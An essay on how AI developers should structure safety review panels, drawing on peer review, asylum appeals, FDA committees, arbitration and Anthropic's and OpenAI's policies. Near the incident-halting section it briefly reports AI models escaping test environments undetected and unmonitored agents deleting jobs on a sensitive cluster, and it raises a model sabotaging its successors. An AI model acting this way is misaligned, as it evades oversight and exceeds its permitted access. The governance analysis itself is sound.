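A unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence when the reviewers' judgments are strongly correlated. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe should lower this to about 2% after three independent approvals from reviewers who are each right 70% of the time. If the three were certain to agree, she should lower it only to about 10%, the same as after one approval.

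Choosing different kinds of people should lower the correlation. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022), Kahneman advises against filling a committee with people of similar background and inclinations, and calls independence the deep principle behind good group decisions. In AI this could mean pairing an evaluator like METR with a security auditor or a specialist in nuclear safety. But an outsider who knows little about AI models may be right much less often, and the earlier example of the 80% reviewer and her two weaker colleagues shows that this can reduce a panel's accuracy more than the lower correlation improves it.

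### How often do expert panels disagree?

The case for panels is strongest if competent reviewers often disagree about the same evidence. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide this variation, which they call noise, into three kinds. Level noise means that some people are generally harsher than others. Pattern noise means that people are harsh about different things, as when one reviewer worries more about cyberattacks and another about biological weapons. Occasion noise means that the same person would judge the same case differently on another day. In *Noise*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of their book, the three recommend combining several judgements instead of relying on one.

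Nobody appears to have measured how noisy reviews of AI safety cases are, but there is good evidence from academic peer review. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, randomly chose 10% of the submitted papers and sent each to two separate committees, which didn't know about the experiment. Each committee had several reviewers, an area chair who recommended a decision and a senior area chair who oversaw the process.

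Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23%). Had both decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 had similar results.

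Many of these papers were borderline. When the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, area chairs said in 48% of responses that the paper could have gone either way. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if some of the decisions that area chairs had marked as borderline are counted as agreement. But in other cases, one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed.

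Voting works badly for this second kind of disagreement. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle flaw, there is a 66% chance that at least one will, but only a 22% chance that two or more will. A panel that votes without sharing its findings would usually outvote the one member who saw the flaw. If she can show it to the others and they can check it, three reviewers are much better than one.

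The NeurIPS reviewers were especially inconsistent about ethics. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics review and the other set flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so there was some agreement, but whether a paper was flagged depended mostly on who read it. Beygelzimer and colleagues say that reviewers were unsure what to flag. AI reviewers could have the same trouble if a developer asks them to report anything "concerning" without saying what counts.

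Larger committees should disagree with each other less, but perhaps not much less. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate pairs of committees. For 2025, he estimated that two committees would disagree on 30% of papers with two reviewers each, 27% with three and 24% with four. So doubling the committees from two reviewers to four removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and his method understated disagreement when he checked simulated committees of four against the NeurIPS experiment.

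### Grant reviewers

Grant reviewers seem to be even noisier. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality, and the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. One of the researchers explained in a university press release, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), that each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores. Two AI evaluators could likewise find the same weaknesses in a safety case and disagree about whether the risk is still "low".

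According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, all of these applications eventually won funding, some after revision. The study probably overstates the noise across all applications, because agreeing on the order of good applications is harder than telling good ones from bad ones.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had the same problem, since NIH had eventually funded all 48 of their proposals too. But they had far more reviewers, 412, with about 26 per proposal. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in panels' average scores that reflects consistent differences between proposals. It was 0.2 with three reviewers, and they estimated that it would take 12 to reach 0.5. Unlike real NIH panels, their reviewers didn't discuss the proposals.

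Hesselberg and colleagues used about 135,000 real reviews from four Norwegian funders, so their sample was not limited to successful applications. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised reliability to 0.50 to 0.65. They estimated that reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

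The researchers also found that removing a few erratic reviewers probably wouldn't help much, because stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in how far each one strayed from colleagues. Reviewers chosen for their expertise strayed about 15% further than others, perhaps because experts notice different things. They expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help more than changing how reviewers behave, though only modestly.

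These figures don't translate directly into the number of reviewers an AI panel needs. AI reviews should be less noisy than grant reviews, because an AI evaluator can run tests, question staff and spend weeks on a case, while a grant reviewer judges how promising an idea is, which is partly a matter of taste. But doctors and biologists have had much longer to agree on what good research looks like than AI evaluators have had to agree on what makes a safety case convincing.

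The need for a panel also varies between cases. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap probably arises because agreement about a rare category tends to be lower. Still, it suggests that one competent reviewer may be enough to reject a hopeless safety case, and that extra reviewers are most useful when the decision is close.

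### Agreement is not accuracy

A panel whose members agree after discussion can look more reliable than it is. Pier (2017) had four mock NIH panels score applications from the same pool. Slides by Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give the results as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, about what chance would produce.

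Something similar happened at NeurIPS, where two committees reached unanimous but opposite decisions on 24 papers. An AI developer that heard from only one such committee would not know that a second might reach the opposite decision. To find out how noisy its reviews are, a review body would have to send some cases to two panels that don't talk to each other.

Comparing two committees' decisions would reveal only some of their errors. If there was a right decision for every NeurIPS paper, one committee was wrong each time the two disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 11.5%, half the rate at which they disagreed. It could have been much higher, because both committees may have been wrong about many of the papers they agreed on.

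Reviewers can agree because they all use the same shortcut. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, NIH reviewers agreed more on the quality of the investigator than on any other criterion. The researchers suspect that reviewers simply counted past grants and publications, which makes scores consistent but not necessarily right. AI reviewers who trusted a developer because of its reputation would also agree, and adding more of them would make the verdict look firmer without making it more accurate.

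### What a panel can't average away

Kahneman said in an interview that pooling the judgements of 12 insurance underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave the bias, although about 8% of the variance would remain even if their errors were independent. The error in a panel's estimate of AI risk can be separated in the same way. The average squared error is the square of the shared bias plus the variance of the panel's average.

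Suppose the true chance that a system causes serious harm is 10%. Reviewers estimate it at 7% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and their errors are otherwise independent. One reviewer's typical error is then the square root of 3² + 4², or 5 points. Averaging four reviewers cuts it to 3.6 points, and averaging 16 cuts it to 3.2. No panel of such reviewers can get below 3 points, because averaging does not remove their shared optimism. Four unbiased reviewers with the same standard deviation would have a typical error of 2 points.

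Panels reduce noise but don't remove bias that their members share. If honest reviewers of the same safety case give very different answers, it is worth paying for more of them. If they give similar answers because they share a funder, a method or the developer's account of the facts, it would be better to spend the money on one reviewer who shares none of these, or on evidence that the developer didn't select.

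## When is one decision-maker enough?

Panels take time and money, so institutions that handle many cases usually have a single person decide most of them and save panels for the rest. The history of American asylum appeals shows that the rule for sorting cases can matter as much as the number of people who decide them.

### Asylum judges and the Board of Immigration Appeals

In the United States, a single immigration judge decides whether a person who fears persecution at home may stay. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. If the two judges heard similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 in every 100. *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that applicants in most of the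 courts it studied were at least four times as likely to win before the most generous judge as before the strictest, even after adjusting for differences between the cases.

Applicants who lose can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which used to decide cases in panels of three. In 1999 the Board began to let one member uphold a judge's decision without giving reasons. According to testimony by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, the member could do this only if the result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the issue was either settled by precedent or too insubstantial for a panel. The Department of Justice's rule *Board of Immigration Appeals* (2002) then sent many more cases to single members to reduce delays. Panels kept cases that raised important new questions, exposed inconsistencies between judges or, with a few exceptions, required the Board to reverse the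 judge.

AILA, which opposed the reform, reported that the share of appeals decided in the immigrant's favour fell from one in four to one in ten, while one-member decisions without reasons rose from 10% to more than 50% of the Board's decisions. But both changes began as soon as the department proposed the new rules. The Board was also under pressure to clear a backlog, and the department was cutting its membership from 23 to 11, so members had reason to fear for their jobs. The figures don't show how much of the fall in successful appeals came from replacing three people with one.

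A comparison between single members and panels is even harder to interpret, because a member who thought the judge was wrong usually had to send the case to a panel. Panels would therefore have ruled for asylum seekers more often even if every member judged every case identically. GAO found that panels ruled for the asylum seeker in 52% of cases and single members in only 7%. Giza, in *The Dangers of Streamlining Immigration*, argues that it makes a big difference to asylum seekers which of the two they get, but the gap in these rates alone doesn't establish this.

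The federal courts provide better evidence that the quality of decisions suffered. The share of Board decisions that immigrants challenged in court rose from about 5% to about 25%. In 2005, Judge Richard Posner wrote that his court had overturned the Board at least partly in 40% of the 136 petitions it decided on the merits in a year. Other courts overturned the Board far less often, and people with strong cases are more likely to go to court. Still, the Board evidently saved some of its time by shifting work to other judges.

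The reform also made upholding a decision easier than changing it, because a member could uphold it with standard wording but had to write an order or involve two colleagues to do anything else. AILA warned that this would tempt members, perhaps unconsciously, to rubber-stamp decisions. In one case that came before Judge Lynch (2003) and her colleagues, the member had decided more than 50 appeals on the same day, or one every ten minutes of a nine-hour day. Her court still upheld the procedure, as did another appeals court in *Denko v. INS*. The Department of Justice defended the procedure by saying that every appeal got the time it needed, and that a single member's decision could be quite detailed and a panel's could be short.

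Single members of the Board of Immigration Appeals sometimes misjudged which cases they could decide alone. In a case about whether refugees who become permanent residents lose their refugee status, the Third Circuit ruled that a member had acted arbitrarily by upholding the decision without an opinion, which deprived the court of the Board's expert view of the law. A reviewer who doesn't notice that a case is difficult will also fail to see that it needs a panel.

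AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a safety officer can approve an update with one click but has to write ten pages and call a meeting to stop it, she will probably approve too many updates. A developer can avoid this by requiring equally detailed written reasons for either decision and having a panel recheck a random sample of her approvals.

### Arbitrators and nuclear commissioners

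Companies that settle disputes through private arbitration have to choose between one arbitrator and three. Under the 2021 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), if the parties haven't agreed on a number, the ICC appoints one arbitrator unless it thinks the dispute warrants three. In a faster procedure for claims of up to $3 million, it can appoint one even if a recent contract calls for three. The rules of the United Nations' trade-law commission generally default to three. A dollar limit is easy to apply, but a small claim can still raise a hard question.

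Some disputes can't wait for three arbitrators. The ICC can then appoint one emergency arbitrator, normally within two days. That arbitrator has 15 days to make an order, which the full tribunal can later change or cancel.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar arrangement. Up to five commissioners, with one vote each, decide its policies by majority. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, they debated from Washington whether to evacuate nearby residents, with very little reliable information. The chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and Pennsylvania's governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

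The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five-member commission, but in 1980 he gave its chair sole authority to act for it in an emergency at a plant it regulates. The chair must keep the other commissioners informed as far as the emergency allows and give them a full report afterwards.

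Temporary emergency powers let one person decide quickly without giving them permanent control, but people may disagree about what counts as an emergency. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, critics in Congress complained that Gregory Jaczko, chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had used his emergency powers without clearly telling his colleagues, and over reactors that the commission didn't regulate. An AI developer that gives someone emergency powers should therefore define what triggers them, and have that person record when the powers begin and end.

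### Aducanumab and advice without power

In the mixed form, a panel advises and an official decides. The panel can do little if the official disagrees. The FDA, for example, approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, against its advisory panel's advice.

The manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped its two main trials in 2019 because early results suggested they would fail. Fuller data then showed a benefit at the high dose in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

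The FDA overruled the committee and approved the drug in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which let it treat the drug's removal of amyloid plaques from the brain as a sign that patients would probably benefit. At the November meeting, the agency had told the committee that it wasn't using amyloid in this way, and it hadn't asked the committee to vote on this basis for approval.

Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Another, David Knopman, had recused himself from the November vote because he had worked on one of the trials. The resignations drew attention to the decision but didn't reverse it.

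The committee's vote may have had more influence outside the FDA. Several large hospitals refused to give patients the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited its coverage mostly to people in clinical trials. Biogen gave up on the drug in 2024. The hospitals and Medicare could read the trial results themselves and might have made the same decisions without the committee, but its public vote made those decisions easier to defend.

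AI evaluators who publish a critical report can't count on an institution like Medicare to act on it. When METR found that one of Anthropic's arguments about automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, Anthropic was free to carry on. A developer could also change its grounds for a decision, as the FDA did. It might ask advisers whether a model is too weak to help a terrorist, hear that it isn't, and then release it on the argument that its safeguards will stop terrorists from using it. To prevent this, a developer could agree to consult its advisers again whenever it changes its argument for a release, and to publish their votes.

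Aducanumab was an unusual case. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied FDA committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with its advisers 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was stricter than the committee. So giving one official the final word doesn't always make decisions more lenient.

### The case for one accountable person

In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, took charge of the application to sell thalidomide in the United States. She repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, although the company kept pressing her. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Kelsey had colleagues who examined the chemistry and pharmacology, but she could hold the drug back without winning a vote, which she might have lost if a majority had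 thought her doubts too weak.

Someone who signs a decision alone has more reason to read the evidence than a member of a panel does. Each panel member may assume that another has checked the difficult appendix. If the panel makes the wrong decision, each can say that she had doubts but went along with the majority. Outsiders can question a single decision-maker about her reasons and replace her if she was careless. A panel might also compromise between two coherent plans by adopting a third that no member would have defended alone.

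Accountability makes people more careful only about the mistakes they expect to be blamed for. An FDA official who approves a dangerous drug can expect newspapers to name her, while patients who suffer because she delayed a good one may never know why. This might help explain why the agency is usually stricter than its advisers when they disagree. For an AI developer's chief executive, the pressures are mostly reversed. Investors will notice at once if he delays a model and a competitor takes his customers, but nobody may ever be able to trace a small increase in the risk of catastrophe to his decision. The argument for a single accountable person is therefore weaker for an executive who wants to release a model than for a safety officer whose job is to stop bad releases.

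### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the final decisions and much of the testing still happen inside the companies.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, staff experts draft a Risk Report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company will train or deploy. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors.

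Two decision-makers are better than one if either can block a release, but the policy has no rule for when they disagree. The officer is also on staff, so presumably answers to the chief executive.

The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only if the "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The argument is that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. It makes sense to require more people's consent for this argument, since almost any developer could use it to excuse almost any release. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people who want to go ahead, decides how to interpret the policy. The officer may therefore decide whether the argument played a major enough role to require approval from the board and the Trust.

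Outside reviewers have even less power. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the risk. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

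Anthropic did not give the Trust the power to request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers until April 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and he thinks it should do so next time. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to share the full unredacted report with all staff who have regular clearance, and promised instead to share it with at least 200 employees. It explained that some of the information had become too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew. That is still far more readers than most panels have, although these employees can only object to a decision, not vote on it.

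OpenAI's arrangement looks more like the FDA's. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

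When OpenAI created that committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee had the power to delay releases. As part of its restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, OpenAI confirmed that the committee could halt a release.

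This gives OpenAI's committee clearer power to stop a release than Anthropic's policy gives the Trust. But in most cases both companies let the chief executive go ahead first and rely on others to object. A part-time director can object only if she learns about the problem in time, and much of what she hears will come from people who work for the chief executive.

### What should determine the number

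The examples suggest six things to consider before choosing between one decision-maker and several.

A panel is worth more when mistakes would be more harmful or more likely. In the earlier example, one reviewer stopped 70% of unsafe systems and a panel of three stopped 78%. If one minor update in 100 is unsafe, the panel prevents one unsafe release in about every 1,200 updates. If one in four models near a danger threshold is unsafe, it prevents one unsafe release in about every 48 models. The panel is 25 times as valuable in the second case, even if each unsafe release would do the same harm.

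Leaving a decision to one person is safer when others can undo it. Restarting a training run is easy. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recover a stolen copy or undo an attack that the model helped with.

The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can act alone in an emergency because a reactor may get worse while the five commissioners confer. A competitor's launch date is urgent only for the company, and it shouldn't count in the same way as a reason to let one person decide.

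Two reviewers can judge a case independently and call in a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same verdict as a majority vote of all three. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two need the third in only 42% of cases.

One decision-maker is more likely to be enough when the standard is clear. For example, one person can check whether a developer ran the required tests. Deciding whether a safety case is "strong" takes more judgement, and individuals can diverge widely when they apply a standard like that, as asylum judges do.

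**Cost.** Expert reviewers are scarce, and a panel that spends its week on trivial updates has less time for dangerous models.

| | Halting a run in an incident | Minor update | Release near a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong yes | Lost time and computing | Usually small | Possibly catastrophic |
| Can others undo it? | Yes | Usually | Only partly |
| Is delay dangerous? | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
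| How clear is the standard? | Clear, if the company sets triggers in advance | Fairly clear | Unclear |
| Who should decide? | One person | One person, with spot checks | A panel that can block release |

### Halting a run during an incident

Suppose AI agents in a training run start probing computers outside the company. One person on duty should be able to stop the run at once, without the chief executive's permission. If only one alarm in 20 is real and a day's halt costs $3 million, stopping is worthwhile if another day of a real incident would do more than $60 million of damage. The company should protect staff who stop a run in good faith and turn out to be wrong, or they will hesitate the next time.

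Even if one person stopped the run, a small panel should decide when to restart it, because delay is no longer dangerous and the people who built the run will be eager to continue. Similarly, in arbitration, the full tribunal can revise an emergency arbitrator's order.

The power to halt is useless if nobody notices the incident. In a letter to Anthropic about its models' escapes from test environments, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, pointed out that the earliest occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz describes another incident from the August report, in which unmonitored agents were running on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because an agent deleted other jobs there, apparently by accident. In both cases, better monitoring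 would have helped more than any change to who has the power to halt.

### Approving a minor update

One competent reviewer should be enough for most small changes to a model that a panel has already assessed. The Board of Immigration Appeals' original criteria adapt quite well here. The earlier assessment should clearly cover the new version, any known flaws should be immaterial, and the update should raise no new safety questions.

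Anthropic used similar reasoning for Claude Opus 5, which was a new model rather than a minor update. It had already rated Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend). It gave Opus 5 the same rating, arguing that the new model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying behaviour. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but the second assessment depends on the first being right. When Anthropic later released Fable 5.1, it rated the risk as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. If a developer changes its assessment of one model, someone should check every approval that relied on the earlier assessment.

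Small changes can add up. If each of ten updates makes a model 5% more capable than the version before it, the final version is 63% more capable than the original, though no single step looked important. The reviewer should therefore compare each update with the last version that a panel fully assessed. Someone outside the product team should decide which updates count as minor, because that decision determines how much scrutiny an update gets.

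### Releasing a model near a danger threshold

A panel is most useful when it is hard to tell whether a model is close to a dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. By August, it was less confident about an internal model, Model 2, than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release the model. That same month, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.

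Both companies were cautious in these cases without an outside panel requiring it, which is evidence that executives can restrain themselves. But the stakes were high, a mistake could have been hard to undo, and the standard was unclear. These are poor conditions for leaving the decision to one person, especially one whose company loses money by waiting.

Either the panel or the chief executive should be able to block a release. The chief executive would remain accountable for releases, because each would need his signature. The company would lose some time and would occasionally hold back a safe model.

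The same rule should apply to extensive internal use. Anthropic could keep Model 2 from the public and still let it do research inside the company, where it would have its best opportunity to sabotage its successors. A panel that voted only on public releases would not consider that risk.

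## How should a panel be composed, and how should it vote?

A developer has a strong interest in who sits on a panel that can block its releases. Companies in arbitration care just as much about who rules on their dispute, and the usual solution there is to let each side name one member.

### Letting each side name a member

In a typical three-member tribunal, each party names one arbitrator and an independent authority names the third, who chairs the tribunal. All three should be neutral, but practitioners agree that the parties' appointees often lean towards the party that named them, according to *Blind Appointments in Arbitration*.

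In 2010, the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg counted the dissents in 150 decisions on disputes between investors and governments. An arbitrator dissented in 34 of the cases, nearly always one appointed by a party that had lost at least part of the case. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Nobody dissented in the other 116 cases, so appointees often accepted a ruling against the party that had named them. Parties also study arbitrators' past decisions before they choose, so a dissenter may already have held the views that led the party to appoint her.

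Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment to get around this problem. They described a hypothetical dispute to professional arbitrators and chose at random which of them to tell which party had appointed them. Knowing this made arbitrators tend to favour that party. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (2016) describes this as an implicit bias, which can affect people who are trying to be neutral. The relationship was imaginary, as in the experiment on auditors, so the size of the effect in a real case remains uncertain.

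Jan Paulsson, another prominent arbitrator, argued in a 2010 lecture that the two sides should agree on every arbitrator or let a neutral body choose them all, rather than each naming its own. Defenders of party appointment reply that people are more likely to trust and obey a tribunal they helped to choose. An appointee can also make sure her colleagues understand her appointer's argument, even if she ends up rejecting it. And a neutral body may keep appointing its own favourites.

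These are reasonable arguments for a dispute between two companies, but they don't carry over well to AI safety. If one member always votes for release and another always votes against, the two cancel out and the chair decides alone. If the chair is right 70% of the time, so is the panel, compared with 78% for three neutral members of the same skill. If the developer names a member and nobody names an opponent, the result is worse, because the developer may control one of the votes. The developer's knowledge of its system is valuable, but its staff can provide that knowledge as witnesses.

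One way to give the parties some say without creating partisans is the "screened" procedure of CPR, an American arbitration institute. Each party picks an arbitrator, but the arbitrators don't learn who picked them. Davis, a lawyer at the firm Aceris, called it a useful compromise, though he knew of no reported case that had used it. Screening addresses only an arbitrator's loyalty to the party that appointed her. A party can still pick someone who already agrees with it, and an abstract in International Law Reporter (2016) treats selection as a separate source of bias.

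Alternatively, under the UN trade-law commission's rules, a neutral authority can send both sides the same list of candidates for a sole or presiding arbitrator. Each side strikes out the names it objects to and ranks the rest, and the authority chooses from those left. An AI review body could copy this if someone, perhaps a government institute, struck out names on the public's behalf. If only the developer could strike out names, it would remove the strictest candidates and leave the most lenient.

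### Mixing kinds of expertise

When somebody contests a nuclear licence in the US, the case can go to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. By law, each board has three members. One must be qualified to run legal proceedings, and the other two have technical or other qualifications that suit the issues in the case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission or its chief administrative judge picks the members, and neither the plant's owner nor its opponents can name one.

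This mixture would suit an AI panel. A lawyer or an experienced judge can keep a clear record of the evidence and make the developer answer the question it was asked, skills that few machine-learning researchers have. Technical members can question the developer's engineers directly, without relying on experts the developer has hired.

But a mixed panel may have only one expert on a given question. If only one of five members is a biologist, the other four will probably follow her on whether a model could help someone make a virus, and her mistakes will go uncorrected, much as if she were the only reviewer. A panel should therefore have at least two members who are competent on each question that could decide the case, and they should come from different organisations so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

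The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

The panel summarises research for governments and doesn't rule on particular models, so it needs breadth more than it needs two experts on each narrow question. Still, a limit on shared affiliations is easy to copy, and the equivalent for a panel of five would be one member per organisation. Two evaluators with different employers can still have the same main donor or use the same tests. Counting a large shared donor as an affiliation would solve part of this problem. Shared nationality matters less when an American panel reviews an American developer than when governments use a panel's verdict to restrict a foreign company's model.

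### How colleagues change each other's votes

Panel members also influence one another. Federal appeals courts in the United States offer good evidence, because they usually hear cases in panels of three and assign judges more or less at random. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) examined thousands of votes in areas such as sex discrimination and environmental law, using the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough measure of the judge's politics.

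In many of these areas, a judge's vote depended on her colleagues' politics as well as her own. Republican appointees voted more liberally when they sat with two Democratic appointees, and Democratic appointees voted more conservatively when they sat with two Republican appointees. Judges voted more extremely when they sat only with appointees of their own party. Colleagues' politics had no such effect in cases about abortion or the death penalty, perhaps because judges' convictions on these subjects were too firm to shift.

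Voting records don't show why judges' votes shifted. A lone Democratic appointee may have been persuaded by good arguments, or she may have decided that a dissent wasn't worth the work and the bad feeling. Her presence may also restrain the other two, because she can threaten to say publicly that they are ignoring the law.

The same thing could happen on an AI safety panel. Three reviewers who already think that fears of AI are exaggerated may reassure each other until they accept an argument that each would have questioned alone, and three alarmed reviewers may push each other in the opposite direction. Including someone who starts from a different view is an easy protection, because the others have to answer her even if she eventually goes along with them.

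### Voting at the same time

The order of voting can also matter. Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees often voted in turn, so later voters heard the earlier votes. The agency then moved to simultaneous voting. After each vote, the committee makes every member's vote public and asks for the reasons.

Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, found that unanimous votes became less common after the change. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, modelled the votes and concluded that some later voters had followed earlier ones. The before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the change, because the FDA also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time, which may have changed who served.

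A simple example suggests how much damage voting in turn could do. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and seven reviewers are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. They hear each other's votes but not the reasons. If the first two vote for release, the third has two opinions against her one and should sensibly follow them, whatever her own tests suggest. So should everyone after her. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the next two are in the same position as the first two were. (This assumes that a reviewer trusts her own tests when the evidence is evenly balanced.)

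| | Voting in turn | Voting at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 83% | 87% |
| Vote is unanimous | 58% | 8% |
| Unanimous vote is wrong | About 1 in 6 | About 1 in 380 |

The panel loses only a few points of accuracy, but its unanimous votes become much less informative, because seven people appear to agree when only two have contributed anything. Outsiders who knew only that the vote was 7–0 would be far too confident in it.

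### Writing first and talking afterwards

Simultaneous voting doesn't undo the influence of earlier discussion. FDA committees still talk before they vote, and in the mock grant panels described earlier, discussion brought members of the same panel into agreement but didn't make different panels agree more with each other. Having members write down their judgements before any discussion preserves what each of them thought independently. It also helps if a member later turns out to have a conflict of interest.

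An AI panel could ask each member for her estimate of the risk, every flaw she found and the result that would change her mind. Someone outside the panel would collect the answers and share them with all members at once. The members would discuss the flaws, check the disputed ones and then all vote again at the same time. The panel would keep both sets of votes.

Discussion is still worthwhile, because it lets one member show the others a flaw they missed. But groups are poor at this without guidance. In an experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985), students read about candidates for a student office and then chose one as a group. When each student had only some of the facts in favour of the best candidate, the groups often failed to choose him, because they spent their time discussing what everyone already knew. A chair who goes through the written list of flaws, starting with those that only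 one member found, makes that mistake less likely.

If a panel needs to produce a number, it can take the median of its members' estimates, which one extreme answer barely moves. Suppose four members put the risk at 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% and a fifth puts it at 90%. The average is about 21% and the median is 4%. Using the median largely ignores the fifth member's estimate, which is right if she had made up her mind in advance but could be disastrous if she found a flaw the others missed. The panel should find out why she said 90% before it uses the median.

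### Majority or unanimity

A safety panel can require more than a simple majority to approve a release. The table shows the results for five reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, and for the same panel if one of them always votes for release.

| Votes needed to release | Unsafe systems stopped | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems stopped with one captured member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 84% | 65% |
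| 4 of 5 | 97% | 53% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.8% | 17% | 99% |

The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to hold back a safe one. If half of the systems are unsafe and no reviewer is captured, a simple majority is best when releasing an unsafe system is less than about 2.3 times as bad. Four votes out of five is best from there up to about 13 times as bad, and unanimity is best beyond that. If only one system in ten is unsafe, these thresholds rise to 21 and 114. The ratio for a minor update is usually below the first threshold. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, it could easily exceed the second.

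The table assumes that members vote according to their own findings, but a unanimity rule can discourage this. A reviewer whose tests suggest danger may notice that her vote matters only if the other four members vote for release, because otherwise the release fails anyway. If half of the systems are unsafe, her tests alone imply a 70% chance of danger, but honest approvals from four competent colleagues would lower it to 7%. She may therefore vote for release. If her colleagues reason the same way, the panel can release a system that several members privately thought was unsafe.

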